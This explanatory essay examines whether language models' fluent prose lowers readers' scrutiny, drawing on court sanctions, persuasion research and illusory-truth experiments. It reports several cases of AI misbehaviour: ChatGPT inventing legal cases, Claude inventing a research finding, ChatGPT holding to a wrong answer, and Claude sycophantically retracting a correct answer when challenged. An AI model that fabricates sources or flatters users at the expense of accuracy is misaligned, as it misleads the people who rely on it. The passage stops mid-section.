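# How Language Models Influence Human Reasoning, and Whether Their Fluency Bypasses Critical Thinking

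## The claim and the ideas behind it

Large language models are computer programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it. People use them through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT to get answers, advice and drafts. The models' output is nearly always grammatical, orderly and confident in tone, whether or not it is right. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have argued about how this affects readers. Some think people evaluate a model's output much as they evaluate anything else, while others think fluent prose keeps readers from stopping to think when they normally would.

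A 2023 court case illustrates the worry. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, was working for a man whose knee was hit by a metal serving cart on an Avianca flight. He needed precedents showing that a bankruptcy had paused a two-year time limit. The judge, Castel (2023), writes in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue the point and then typed requests such as "show me more cases". The chatbot produced case names, citations and passages of legal reasoning. Six of the decisions that the lawyers later gave the court did not exist. Schwartz had quoted from the excerpts without seeing the full text of any of them, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing after reading it only for "a flow" and for large grammatical errors. "I just never thought it could be made up," Schwartz told the court, which fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

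Such cases have since become routine. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that the legal scholar Damien Charlotin has logged 2,334 court cases involving AI-invented material. The quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of 2026 to 376 in the third quarter, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models. Better models leave fewer errors for lawyers to miss, so the decline doesn't show whether lawyers now check more.

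Many writers attribute episodes like this one to the prose itself. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, argues that readers mistake plausible wording for truth because models are fluent and people are "primed to trust" fluency. He and his colleagues call this "epistemia". *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the term more formally and argues that the harm lies in skipping evaluation, however often the model is right. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) goes further and states as fact that AI text "is optimized to bypass human epistemic vigilance", meaning the mental processes people use to judge whether a speaker and a message deserve belief. Developers do train models towards answers that people prefer, but it still needs to be shown that people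 prefer those answers because they are less vigilant. Maynard's *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument and, more cautiously, presents it as a hypothesis that has yet to be tested directly.

The Avianca case supports the claim less than it first appears to. Schwartz testified that he took ChatGPT for a "super search engine", and someone who believes that a tool retrieves documents has a reason to trust it that is unrelated to style. He also badly wanted the cases to exist. Before one of his submissions, he looked for the lead case, *Varghese*, couldn't find it, and didn't say so. LoDuca was trusting a colleague of more than twenty-five years. The text of *Varghese* that the lawyers eventually handed over was also poorly written. Judge Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish" and noted the unpaired quotation marks. Schwartz did say that the analysis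 "sounded authentic", so its style may have played some part, though the judge had good reason to doubt his accounts.

### Five claims in one

What sounds like a single claim about fluency has five parts, and each could be true or false on its own.

1. Language models change what people believe.
2. Fluency produces the change, rather than the facts supplied, the reputation of the source or the reader's own wishes.
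3. Fluency works by reducing scrutiny, the effortful checking of a claim against evidence, logic or what one already knows.
4. The effect is as strong for false statements as for true ones.
5. All this happens outside the laboratory, when people use models for purposes of their own.

If a model changed minds by giving good arguments, that would support the first part of the claim but none of the next three. Fluency might also make everything a model writes slightly more credible while readers kept checking it as before, so that it affected their beliefs without disabling their judgment. Quattrociocchi's concept of epistemia, at least in its academic form, does not require the fourth part, because under that concept an unexamined true belief is also a harm.

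People can also stop checking without anyone persuading them. In a survey of the risks AI poses to collective knowledge, Hewitt, Lin and colleagues (2026) list cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool, as a separate mechanism from persuasion and manipulation. A student who pastes in a chatbot's answer to save time has offloaded the work, and might have done so even if the answer had been clumsily written.

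### Two meanings of fluency

A text has linguistic fluency when it is grammatical, well organised and confident in tone, whereas processing fluency is how easy a reader finds the text to take in.

Researchers measure the two differently. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) scores documents, without needing readers, for rhetorical intensity and for genuine signs of how well the writer knows the subject. Model-written texts scored higher than both groups of human texts on a measure of rhetorical intensity relative to those signs of knowledge. Processing fluency depends on a reader, and experimenters can alter it without changing a word, for instance by printing the same sentence in a colour that barely stands out from the page.

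Polished writing is often easy to read, but most people would struggle with a polished paragraph on the tax treatment of derivatives, and even a misspelt slogan is easy to read after they have seen it a hundred times. The polished paragraph may even persuade because it is hard to read. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) points out that a reader who equates science with command of terminology will take dense jargon as a sign of trustworthiness.

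Writers on AI tend to shift between the two meanings of fluency. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), for example, grounds its "fluency fallacy" in research on ease of processing and, in the same sentence, in findings about how articulate a machine seems. Decades of experiments on ease of reading apply to chatbots only if chatbot answers are easier to read than what people would otherwise have read, which varies with the topic and the reader.

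### Routes to belief

The psychology behind the claim comes mostly from dual-process accounts, which divide thinking into a fast kind that takes no effort and a slow kind that uses attention and working memory. In a standard puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but those who check find that it costs 5. In the common version of the theory, people keep the fast answer unless they switch to slow thinking, which they are more likely to do when something feels wrong. Text that is easy to read produces less of that feeling. However, a quick judgment is not automatically a bad one, since fast thinking is often right and people can use slow thinking to defend what they already believed.

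Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, developed in the 1980s, applies a similar division to persuasion. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about the arguments in a message. People do more of it when they have a motive, such as a personal stake, and when they have enough time, knowledge and freedom from distraction. When people elaborate a lot, they take the central route, and the quality of the arguments determines whether they are persuaded. When they elaborate little, they take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise, the number of arguments and perhaps the polish of the writing. Most real cases fall somewhere between the two.

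Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested this in 1981 by playing students a recorded message in favour of a compulsory examination before graduation. Some heard strong arguments and others weak ones, and the supposed author was either an expert commission or a high-school class. The strength of the arguments mattered most when the examination was due soon enough to affect the students, while the author's standing mattered more when it was ten years off. Researchers still use the design because it lets them infer how people were thinking from what persuaded them, without asking them.

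Fluency can serve as a peripheral cue that replaces scrutiny, as the claim requires. But clear writing also helps readers follow an argument and therefore find its flaws. The theory allows for both effects, so we can't tell from it alone whether fluency bypasses critical thinking.

People often scrutinize a message by counterarguing, which means raising objections to it, aloud or silently, as they receive it. Researchers usually measure this by asking people to write down what they thought as they read, then counting the objections. A low count may mean that the reader stopped looking for faults or that the message had few. To tell which, researchers have to compare the count with one for a visibly weak message.

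Whether influence by fluency counts as persuasion depends on how persuasion is defined. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define influence as any change in someone's beliefs or behaviour, and persuasion as influence that appeals to a person's thinking in a way the person could in principle resist. Persuasion can be rational, relying on open reasons and evidence, or manipulative, covertly exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. Deception is manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines persuasion more narrowly, as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Most research on AI uses the broader definition, so a finding of "persuasion" does not by itself show that anyone was reasoning.

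If fluency does lower scrutiny, it counts as manipulation under either scheme, even if nobody intended it. A reader persuaded by good prose would not offer the prose as a reason for the belief, and might drop the belief on finding out. Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no clear line between the categories in real conversations. Their example is the selective use of facts, where a reader can inspect each statement but not how the statements were chosen.

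### Accepting without checking

Nobody checks most of what they read, and nobody could. Maynard himself notes that thorough evaluation of every incoming claim would cost too much, which makes provisional acceptance a sensible default. A rough rule shows when it stops being sensible. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong one and *c* the cost of checking. If a check reliably catches errors, it is worth making when

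(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an answer is 95% likely to be right, an error would waste 20 minutes, and checking takes two minutes. The expected loss from not checking is only one minute, so the reader is better off trusting the answer. For a lawyer filing in federal court, the loss from an error, *L*, is far larger, so Schwartz should have checked even if ChatGPT had been right 99 times in 100.

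Ease of reading can itself be decent evidence of truth. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach make the case with Bayes' theorem in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*: if most of the statements a person has met are true, fluency is a reliable cue. Some invented numbers show how this works. Say that half of all the claims someone might face are true, that 40% of the true ones feel easy because she has met them before, and that only 10% of the false ones do. The chance that an easy claim is true is then

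(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8.

Suppose a source's false statements feel easy just as often as its true ones. The two likelihoods cancel, so ease carries no information, and the probability that an easy statement is true returns to its starting value of 0.5. Many writers fear this is the case with language models. Yet if the source is right 95% of the time, an easy claim from it is still 95% likely to be true, and the source's track record gives the reader good reason to accept it.

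Two incidents from 2026 suggest that catching a language model's errors depends heavily on what the reader can check. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Anthropic's chatbot Claude to summarise a study. The well-written summary reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth caught the error only because he had co-written the study, which did not look at memory at all. In *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, Landymore (2026) reports on a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounts the letter e's in a word and sticks to its answer. The user could count the letters and did not give way. Both errors were confidently worded, but neither convinced a reader who could test it. People publish the mistakes they catch, so stories like these don't show how many go unnoticed.

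Acceptance alone is poor evidence that people have bypassed critical thinking. Better evidence would be a failure to distinguish true answers from false ones, or good arguments from bad ones. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* proposes to measure its fallacy as E[*S* | *V* = 0], the average plausibility *S* that people assign to invalid decisions (*V* = 0), but concedes that a high average could reflect either lenient judging or an illusion. The scores for valid decisions are also needed. Suppose readers of rough prose rate the plausibility of false answers at 50 out of 100 and true answers at 70. If polishing the prose raises the scores to 60 and 80, readers find both kinds of answer more credible but still distinguish them as well as before. If the scores instead become 65 and 70, the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 5, as we would expect if readers were scrutinizing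 the answers less.

A drop in counterarguing against weak messages would also support the claim. Any effect of style with the content held fixed would be less direct evidence, because it would show that fluency matters but not that it works by stopping readers from checking. Maynard suggests comparing AI text with equally fluent human text, and adding hedges or hesitations to AI answers to see whether they lose credibility. But hedges change the content as well as the style. "The bridge is probably safe" asserts less than "The bridge is safe", so a reader who believes the second more firmly may be reading accurately.

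### How studies report effects

In persuasion experiments, participants usually rate how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, and researchers compare those who received a persuasive message with a control group that did not. They need the control group because answers drift when people face the same question twice. In stricter designs, the control group also talks to the same chatbot, but about an unrelated subject, so chatting itself cannot explain the result. If agreement rises from 50 to 61 after a conversation on the topic and from 50 to 51 after an unrelated one, the effect is 10 percentage points. Simon reports an effect of about that size for a British study with more than 42,000 participants.

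Other studies report effects in standard deviations (SDs), dividing the shift by the spread of opinion in the sample. If the spread is 25 points, a 10-point shift is 10 / 25 = 0.4 SD. On a more divisive question, where the spread is 35 points, the same shift is 0.29 SD. Two studies can therefore find effects that are the same size in one unit but not in the other.

Relative percentages are a third format and tend to sound larger. In the British study, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single static message. If conversation shifted opinion by 10 points, the static message shifted it by roughly 7, a difference of about 3 points. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. Studies of reliance on AI advice mostly measure the share of people who adopt a wrong answer, so a 10-point rise in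 those studies means that ten more people in every hundred got it wrong.

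## Theories of why fluent AI text might escape scrutiny

Fluent prose can bypass people's checking only if they normally check what they are told. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people check nearly all the time, mostly without noticing. People get much of what they know from others, who may be mistaken or gain by misleading them. If people had no defence against this, listening would often do them more harm than good. Sperber and colleagues therefore think that the ability to judge messages evolved together with the ability to send them.

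### Epistemic vigilance

Some of this vigilance concerns the source. A reliable informant must be competent (she has the information) and benevolent (she intends to share it honestly). Both depend on the topic and the occasion. An expert on Japanese prints, for example, may be a good guide to them except when she is selling one. Assessing every speaker this way takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form quickly. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues cite, people's judgments of how trustworthy a face looked after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with judgments made without a time limit.

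People also check the content. To understand a sentence, a listener has to call up some related beliefs, and the new claim may clash with them. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22. You know that medical training takes many years, so you have to trust either Lucy or your earlier belief a little less. The check takes little extra effort because understanding the sentence has already brought the relevant beliefs to mind, but it misses false claims that don't clash with those beliefs.

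Psychologists disagree about when people check what they are told. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued in the early 1990s that people first believe whatever they understand and reject it afterwards, if at all. They asked participants to learn Hopi words from statements such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. Participants distracted during the FALSE signal tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants could infer nothing from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so they had no reason to keep track. When other researchers ran a similar experiment with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

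Sperber and colleagues argue that people understand a claim and check it at the same time. A listener adopts a tentative "stance of trust" to work out what the speaker means, and accepts the claim only if the checking finds no reason to doubt it. They compare this to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but still loosely monitor everyone's path and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly.

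### Honest non-signals

In January 2026, Maynard posted his hypothesis about how this system handles chatbots. People judge a speaker by cues such as hesitation, hedging, signs of self-interest and past record, and they learned what most of these mean by dealing with other people. A chatbot's answers are fluent, helpful and free of any visible wish to sell something. Maynard calls these features "honest non-signals". They are real, and in a person they would usually indicate knowledge and goodwill, but in a language model they come from training and are present whether or not the answer is right. Under his hypothesis, a reader looking for reasons to doubt finds none and accepts the answer, so the checking can work normally and still let a wrong answer through.

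Maynard argues that people discount easy claims, such as an advertiser's superlatives, because everyone can see that boasting takes no effort and that the advertiser wants a sale. But a chatbot's well-organised answer to a reader's question looks as though somebody took trouble over it. It is also offered as help, so it may not arouse the suspicion that an obvious attempt to persuade would, even if the company behind the chatbot has interests of its own.

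*Honest Non-Signals* (Mishra, 2026) gives an apology as another example of a non-signal. Mishra showed Claude a doctored version of a well-known optical illusion in which one circle really was larger than the other, and Claude identified the larger one. When Mishra asked whether this was just the illusion, Claude apologised and said the circles were the same size. A person who backs down has usually reconsidered, but Mishra argues that Claude backed down because apologies commonly follow challenges in the text it learned from.

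Maynard proposes four ways in which chatbots might lower readers' scrutiny. Readers may take ease of reading as a sign of truth, an effect studied in many experiments, although a model writes false statements as smoothly as true ones. They may respond to a chatbot's warmth and apparent competence as they would to a trustworthy expert's, although a model faces no consequences for being wrong and may not show where its knowledge ends. They may ask a chatbot whether an argument is good or a source reliable instead of judging for themselves. Finally, training on human preferences can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, without the scheming that people look for in a flatterer.

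As with other cognitive offloading, people may let a language model evaluate something for them regardless of how its answer is worded. Evidence that they do this therefore does not show that fluent prose is the cause.

Maynard expects the effect to weaken when users have been warned that the system is unreliable, know they are making an important decision, have often seen the system fail, know the subject well, or are comparing its answers with other sources. In the Avianca case, Schwartz went ahead despite the high stakes and a failed search for his lead case, so either these conditions protect people less than Maynard expects or something other than fluency explains his decision.

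The conditions also limit the hypothesis mostly to casual questions, where accepting an answer without checking it is often sensible. The worry becomes more serious if people carry habits from casual use into important decisions, as Maynard assumes they do.

Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others. They use chatbots more, they may be overconfident that they would notice a problem, and they often work a model so closely into their thinking that its suggestions feel like their own. They are also good at finding reasons for what they already believe. In a study by Dan Kahan and colleagues, more numerate people were more politically polarised because they used their skill selectively. This seems to conflict with Maynard's view that expertise protects people. He answers that an expert programmer may catch every invented function name and still not notice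 how the model has framed the problem. He concedes that experience might equally make such users better judges.

Maynard cites large persuasion experiments as evidence for the hypothesis as a whole, but acknowledges that direct tests "remain to be conducted". The experiments measured short-term changes in attitude, which good arguments could also have produced.

### The cost of sounding knowledgeable

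*Beyond "Made with AI"* grounds the hypothesis in an older argument about signals, the biologist Amotz Zahavi's 1975 handicap principle, which holds that a signal is reliable only if sending it burdens the sender. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, gives a standard example in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Some gazelles jump on the spot when they see a pack of wild dogs. An old or lame gazelle can't do this, so the jumping is evidence that the animal would outrun the dogs. If every gazelle could do it easily, the dogs would learn nothing from it.

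Magnus points out in *On trusting chatbots* that people who can write like physicists have usually learned some physics, which gives readers some reason to believe them. This was never a perfect guide, since some people learn little more than the jargon. Language models learn the style from text and can apply it to claims that no physicist would make.

Bayes' theorem, applied earlier to statements that feel easy, works for writers too. The numbers are again invented. Suppose that half of the people who write about a technical topic know it well, and that 90% of the knowledgeable writers are fluent but only 30% of the ignorant ones. The chance that the writer of a fluent piece is knowledgeable is then

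(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

If fluency is three times as common among knowledgeable sources as among others, it should raise a reader's confidence that a source is knowledgeable from 50% to 75%. If all sources are equally fluent, whether or not they are knowledgeable, confidence should stay at 50%. A reader who still treats fluency as three-to-one evidence will end up at 75%, 25 percentage points too high.

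Fluency also becomes a weaker signal of knowledge in human writing when ignorant writers polish their work with chatbots. If 80% of them now seem fluent, a fluent text should raise confidence that its writer is knowledgeable only from 50% to 53%. Maynard used Claude 4.5 as an assistant throughout the drafting of his own paper, so its polish is weak evidence of how well he knows the literature. His statement that he verified every claim and citation is better evidence, since a mistake would embarrass him.

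A good track record is reason enough to accept a model's answers, whatever their style. If a model is right 95% of the time, a reader who wrongly treated fluency as tripling the odds that an answer is correct would be about 98% confident, which is a small error. The same habit leads to a larger error when models are less reliable. Marcus Kubsch, a researcher in science education, cites one such case in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*. A leading model drafted research proposals without drawing on the literature, and 44.5% of its references turned out to be made up. Each reference had about a 55% chance of being real, but the same reader would put the chance at about 79%.

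Much therefore depends on whether users can know a model's track record. Magnus doubts they can, because accuracy varies with the model, the topic and the wording of the question, and because companies keep changing their products. Testing a chatbot on topics they know may not help users much either. In 2023, ChatGPT gave Magnus a fairly good account of inductive risk, a well-known debate in the philosophy of science, but then got a related but obscure thesis completely wrong. Models have improved since then, but users still need to know which kinds of question a model gets wrong.

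### Epistemia

The signalling argument is about what readers infer from fluency, while *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* puts more weight on the evaluation that a finished answer lets them skip. Search engine users have to compare and judge a list of documents, while a chatbot gives them a single text that no longer shows the disagreements among sources, so the evaluation seems to be already done. In epistemia, plausible wording replaces judgment, and users feel informed without having done the work of forming a justified belief.

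The paper distinguishes this from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking. It argues that trusting a machine too much means treating it as something that could deserve trust, which a language model can't because it has no beliefs and no way of testing any. This argument is unconvincing because a thermometer has no beliefs either, yet people sensibly rely on it because someone has calibrated it. The paper also goes too far in claiming that search and other tools make a model's answers more convincing without adding to what the model knows. A model that runs the code it has just written and fixes what fails has tested its output against something other than patterns in text.

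The claim about readers does not depend on the claim about machines. In *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026) imagine a graduate student who has a model draft a review article, refines the phrasing and submits it. The article reads well, but she struggles to defend its main argument when asked. She may not believe anything false. Kuhn and colleagues see her loss of control over the reasoning as the central problem and her excessive trust in the text as secondary. Epistemia covers her case, but the signalling argument hardly applies because it concerns how strongly to believe something.

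The breadth of the concept makes it hard to test. Because epistemia is supposed to persist even when every answer is right, error rates can neither confirm nor refute it. Researchers would have to measure how people evaluate answers, perhaps by asking them to justify an answer they had accepted. They would also need to compare these people with others who got the same answer from an encyclopedia, since encyclopedia readers often accept ready-made answers too.

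### The case that people are hard to fool

In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier uses the theory of vigilance to reach a much more reassuring conclusion, that people are good at filtering what others tell them. He argues that if people lost out on average by listening to others, they would have evolved to stop listening. Chimpanzees, which have little reason to trust one another, mostly ignore a human who points to help them find something. Humans take in far more from others, which is safe only because they filter it well.

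Mercier supports this with evidence of how little people change their minds. When people estimate the length of the Nile and then learn someone else's estimate, they shift on average only a third of the way towards it. He says most propaganda and advertising persuades few people. Tired or distracted people change their minds less than alert ones do, though we would expect the opposite if inattention made people easier to persuade. But good arguments do change minds. For example, people who are confident of a wrong answer to a logic puzzle usually give it up when someone demonstrates the right one. Mercier thinks people err more often by rejecting true claims than by accepting false ones.

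In the 80,000 Hours interview, Mercier says he isn't worried about language models, though he adds that he doesn't know much about them. His main reason is that attention is scarce. The internet already holds more articles than anyone could read, so a machine that writes more of them, or better ones, will persuade few people. This is a good argument about propaganda, but it is weaker when applied to chatbots, because someone who types in a question is already paying attention to the answer. Mercier also grants that a brilliant philosopher would persuade more readers by talking to each of them than by writing a book. He doubts that anyone could do this on a large scale because people don't have the time, but chatbots offer this kind of conversation to anyone who opens one.

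In a reply published in 2026, Kubsch accepts Mercier's account of human conversation. A confident human speaker has interests that listeners can weigh and a reputation that suffers when the confidence proves misplaced, so sounding sure is some evidence of being right. Training a model to give answers that people like produces the same confident manner without those interests or that reputation. Kubsch argues that people's ability to judge is unimpaired, but the "cue ecology is broken". With no real speaker to assess, a reader may imagine an expert based on the answer's tone and vocabulary. Citations help only readers who check them, because an invented reference looks just like a genuine one.

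Readers can still check the content, but only as far as their knowledge allows. Kubsch imagines a student who asks a chatbot why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The right answer is that some of the ball's energy turns into heat and sound when it hits the floor. If the chatbot answers that each bounce uses up energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved will reject this at once. But the chatbot might instead answer that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the rising ball and so dissipates some of its energy. The terminology is correct, but the explanation is wrong because the ball regains the kinetic energy it lost while rising as gravity pulls it back down. To see this, the student has to think beyond what the question first brought to mind, and the confident terminology may make that seem unnecessary.

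Kubsch probably underrates the information readers still have for judging a chatbot's reliability. The company that sells a chatbot has a reputation, even though the chatbot stakes none on a particular answer, and users remember being misled. Maynard points out that people learned to distrust advertising over the twentieth century, and they might learn to discount AI fluency faster. Kubsch cites research in which people preferred a confident source until it made an error, then came to trust one whose confidence matched its accuracy. But people can learn this way only if they discover the errors, and they are least likely to discover the ones that sound most plausible.

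### Where the predictions differ

Researchers could give people the same claims in rough and polished prose, telling some that a person wrote the text and others that a language model did. Readers who understand that a model can produce polished prose effortlessly should give polish less weight when the text is labeled as AI-written. That result would fit Mercier's view that people judge sources well. If people carry over habits learned from human writers, as Maynard and Kubsch fear, polish should add about as much credibility under either label. Maynard also raises the possibility that fluency adds more credibility to AI text than to equally fluent human text.

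Distraction should have opposite effects under different theories. Mishra holds, much as Gilbert did, that belief is the default and doubt takes effort, so distracted readers should accept more of what a chatbot writes. If Mercier is right, distracted readers should change their minds less. Maynard does not discuss distraction directly, but he expects the strongest effects in casual use, which is closer to Mishra's view.

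When readers don't know enough to judge a claim, Mercier expects them to keep their existing view unless they trust the source or can follow an argument for the claim. Kubsch expects well-calibrated readers to check other sources or leave the question open, and other readers to judge the claim by how much they trust the expert they imagine behind the text. Imagining an expert can also make readers less trusting, since someone with reason to distrust science may reject a correct answer because it sounds scientific.

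Comparing experienced chatbot users with novices would provide another test. If Maynard's speculation about sophisticated users is right, experienced users should accept at least as many subtle errors as novices, even though they catch more obvious ones. If people learn from the mistakes they discover, experienced users should catch more errors of both kinds.

Epistemia, in which fluent wording takes the place of judgment, is harder to distinguish from reasonable deference, because both would lead people to check less as models improve. They differ in which answers people check. People who defer sensibly will check a drug dose more carefully than film trivia, look up references where a model is known for inventing them, and become warier after catching it in a mistake. People affected by epistemia will check just as little on questions the model often gets wrong, as long as the prose stays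 smooth.

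## Laboratory tests of whether easy reading makes claims more believable

Psychologists can test whether ease of reading affects belief by showing people the same sentence in an easier or a harder form and asking whether it is true. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists several ways to vary the difficulty, such as changing the contrast between print and background, the font, the clarity of a recording or the familiarity of the speaker's accent. An accent may also change what listeners think of the speaker, but the colour of the print has no bearing on whether a sentence is true.

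### Print contrast

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some statements were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

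The effect of clear print on belief may also be unreliable. A 2008 experiment suggested that clear print makes a statement more believable when it comes as a surprise after a run of faint statements. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies that tried to reproduce this result. Neither the contrast of the print nor the surprise affected how true people thought the statements were. Participants did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the clearer print had made reading easier. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their results with the published ones, the effect of contrast looked less robust than researchers had thought.

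Colour contrast is an unusually clean test because it changes how easy a statement is to read without changing the wording. If it shifts belief by 0.13 standard deviations or not at all, ease of reading can't explain large changes of mind, unless good prose affects ease of reading much more than colour contrast does.

### Repetition

Repetition has a larger and better-established effect. In a typical experiment, participants see a list of obscure statements and later judge the truth of a second list, which mixes those statements with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that people find a statement easier to process the second time and take the ease as a sign of truth.

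Alice Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 studies in 2010 and estimated the illusory truth effect at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, depending on how the studies measured it. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. Small studies with weak results seem to be missing from the literature, and after correcting for this they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations.

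Repetition increased belief in false statements (0.33 SD) about as much as in true ones (0.46 SD), and the difference could easily be due to chance. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17 SD) than for trivia and similar statements (0.41 SD). The headlines may have been less ambiguous, or people may read headlines more warily.

The effect depends heavily on what people do when they first meet a statement. It was 0.47 SD when participants simply took the statements in, but only 0.10 SD, not clearly different from zero, when they had to judge whether each one was true. Ye and colleagues suggest that judging a statement makes people draw on what they know and rely less on ease, although the protection seems to fade after about two days. General warnings that some statements were false made no detectable difference. These results suggest that scrutiny weakens the influence of ease. Experiments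 of this kind don't test whether ease weakens scrutiny, which is what the claim about chatbots requires.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from ease. According to a rival account, the referential theory, people judge a statement true when it connects with things in memory that fit together, and repetition strengthens those connections. A chatbot's answer to a new question would not have this advantage, however well written. Colour contrast has smaller effects than repetition, but a reviewer of the meta-analysis points out in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) that this doesn't show that ease accounts for only part of the effect unless researchers first match the two for how easy they make a statement feel.

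People can learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Christian Unkelbach put participants through a training phase in which easy statements tended to be false. Afterwards, they rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. This happened even in an experiment where the training used only colour contrast to make statements easier or harder to read. The finding lends some support to the idea that people could learn to discount a chatbot's fluency.

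### People who know better

In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported that knowledge does little to protect people from the effect of repetition. Repetition made false statements more believable even when they contradicted what participants knew, such as the statement that the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots is a sari. Researchers had long assumed that repetition affects only claims people can't judge for themselves.

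Fazio and colleagues explained this with a model in which ease comes first, so that people who rely on it answer "true" without consulting what they know. In the rival model, people search their memory first and fall back on ease only if they find nothing. Let *K* be the chance that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge, *F* the chance of relying on ease, and *G* the chance of guessing "true" when neither helps. If ease comes first, the probability of accepting a false statement is

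*F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*.

If knowledge comes first, it is

(1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*].

Suppose that *K* is 0.9, *G* is 0.5 and repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.2. In the first model, the chance of accepting the falsehood rises from 14.5% to 24%. In the second, it rises only from 5.5% to 6%, because people rely on ease only when they don't remember the truth.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reexamined the two models and found that slightly revised versions fitted the data from earlier studies about equally well. To distinguish between them, a new experiment with 198 people included falsehoods that most people would find implausible. Repetition raised acceptance of these by 0.17 SD, compared with 0.25 SD for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 SD for true statements. The model in which knowledge comes first fitted this pattern well, while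 the other fitted it badly.

In a second experiment, 126 students read a hint before judging some of the statements. For example, they read that helicopters need fuel while gliders do not, and then judged the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine. The hints made participants much more accurate but did not shrink the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted the data better than its rival, though this time neither fitted well.

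Knowledge therefore seems to protect people, but not completely. Someone who knows a subject should reject most fluent falsehoods about it, as Illingworth did when Claude misdescribed his study. The experiments are more worrying for readers who ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

### The Doctor Fox lecture

People who worry about fluent chatbots usually have in mind an impressive manner with little substance, not just legible print. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published the classic study of this, known as the "Doctor Fox" lecture, in 1973. They hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and coached him to lecture on game theory and the education of doctors. He delivered the lecture with warmth and humour, but it was full of double talk, invented words and contradictions. The 55 people who saw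 it live or on film included psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers. Most rated it favourably and said it had stimulated their thinking.

The study had no comparison group, so we don't know how the same people would have rated a sensible lecture, or the same nonsense in a dull voice. Dr Fox also came with impressive credentials, and listeners may have blamed themselves for what they couldn't follow. Most importantly, the questionnaire measured how much they liked the lecture, not whether they believed it. When Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to students some forty years later, the students also enjoyed it but didn't think they had learned much.

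An engaging manner can also help people learn. Ware and Reed Williams followed up the original study by separately varying a lecture's content and the liveliness of its delivery. Lively lectures got higher ratings from students and led to better scores on a test of the material. A chatbot's clear style might likewise help readers absorb what it writes, including any errors.

### Hard fonts and harder thinking

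The best-known evidence that ease also makes people think less came from Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues in 2007. They gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball problem. Some students read the puzzles in clear black type and others in small, pale grey italics. Of those with the clear type, 90% got at least one puzzle wrong, compared with 35% of those with the grey type. Alter and colleagues concluded that difficulty prompts people to stop trusting their first answer and reason carefully.

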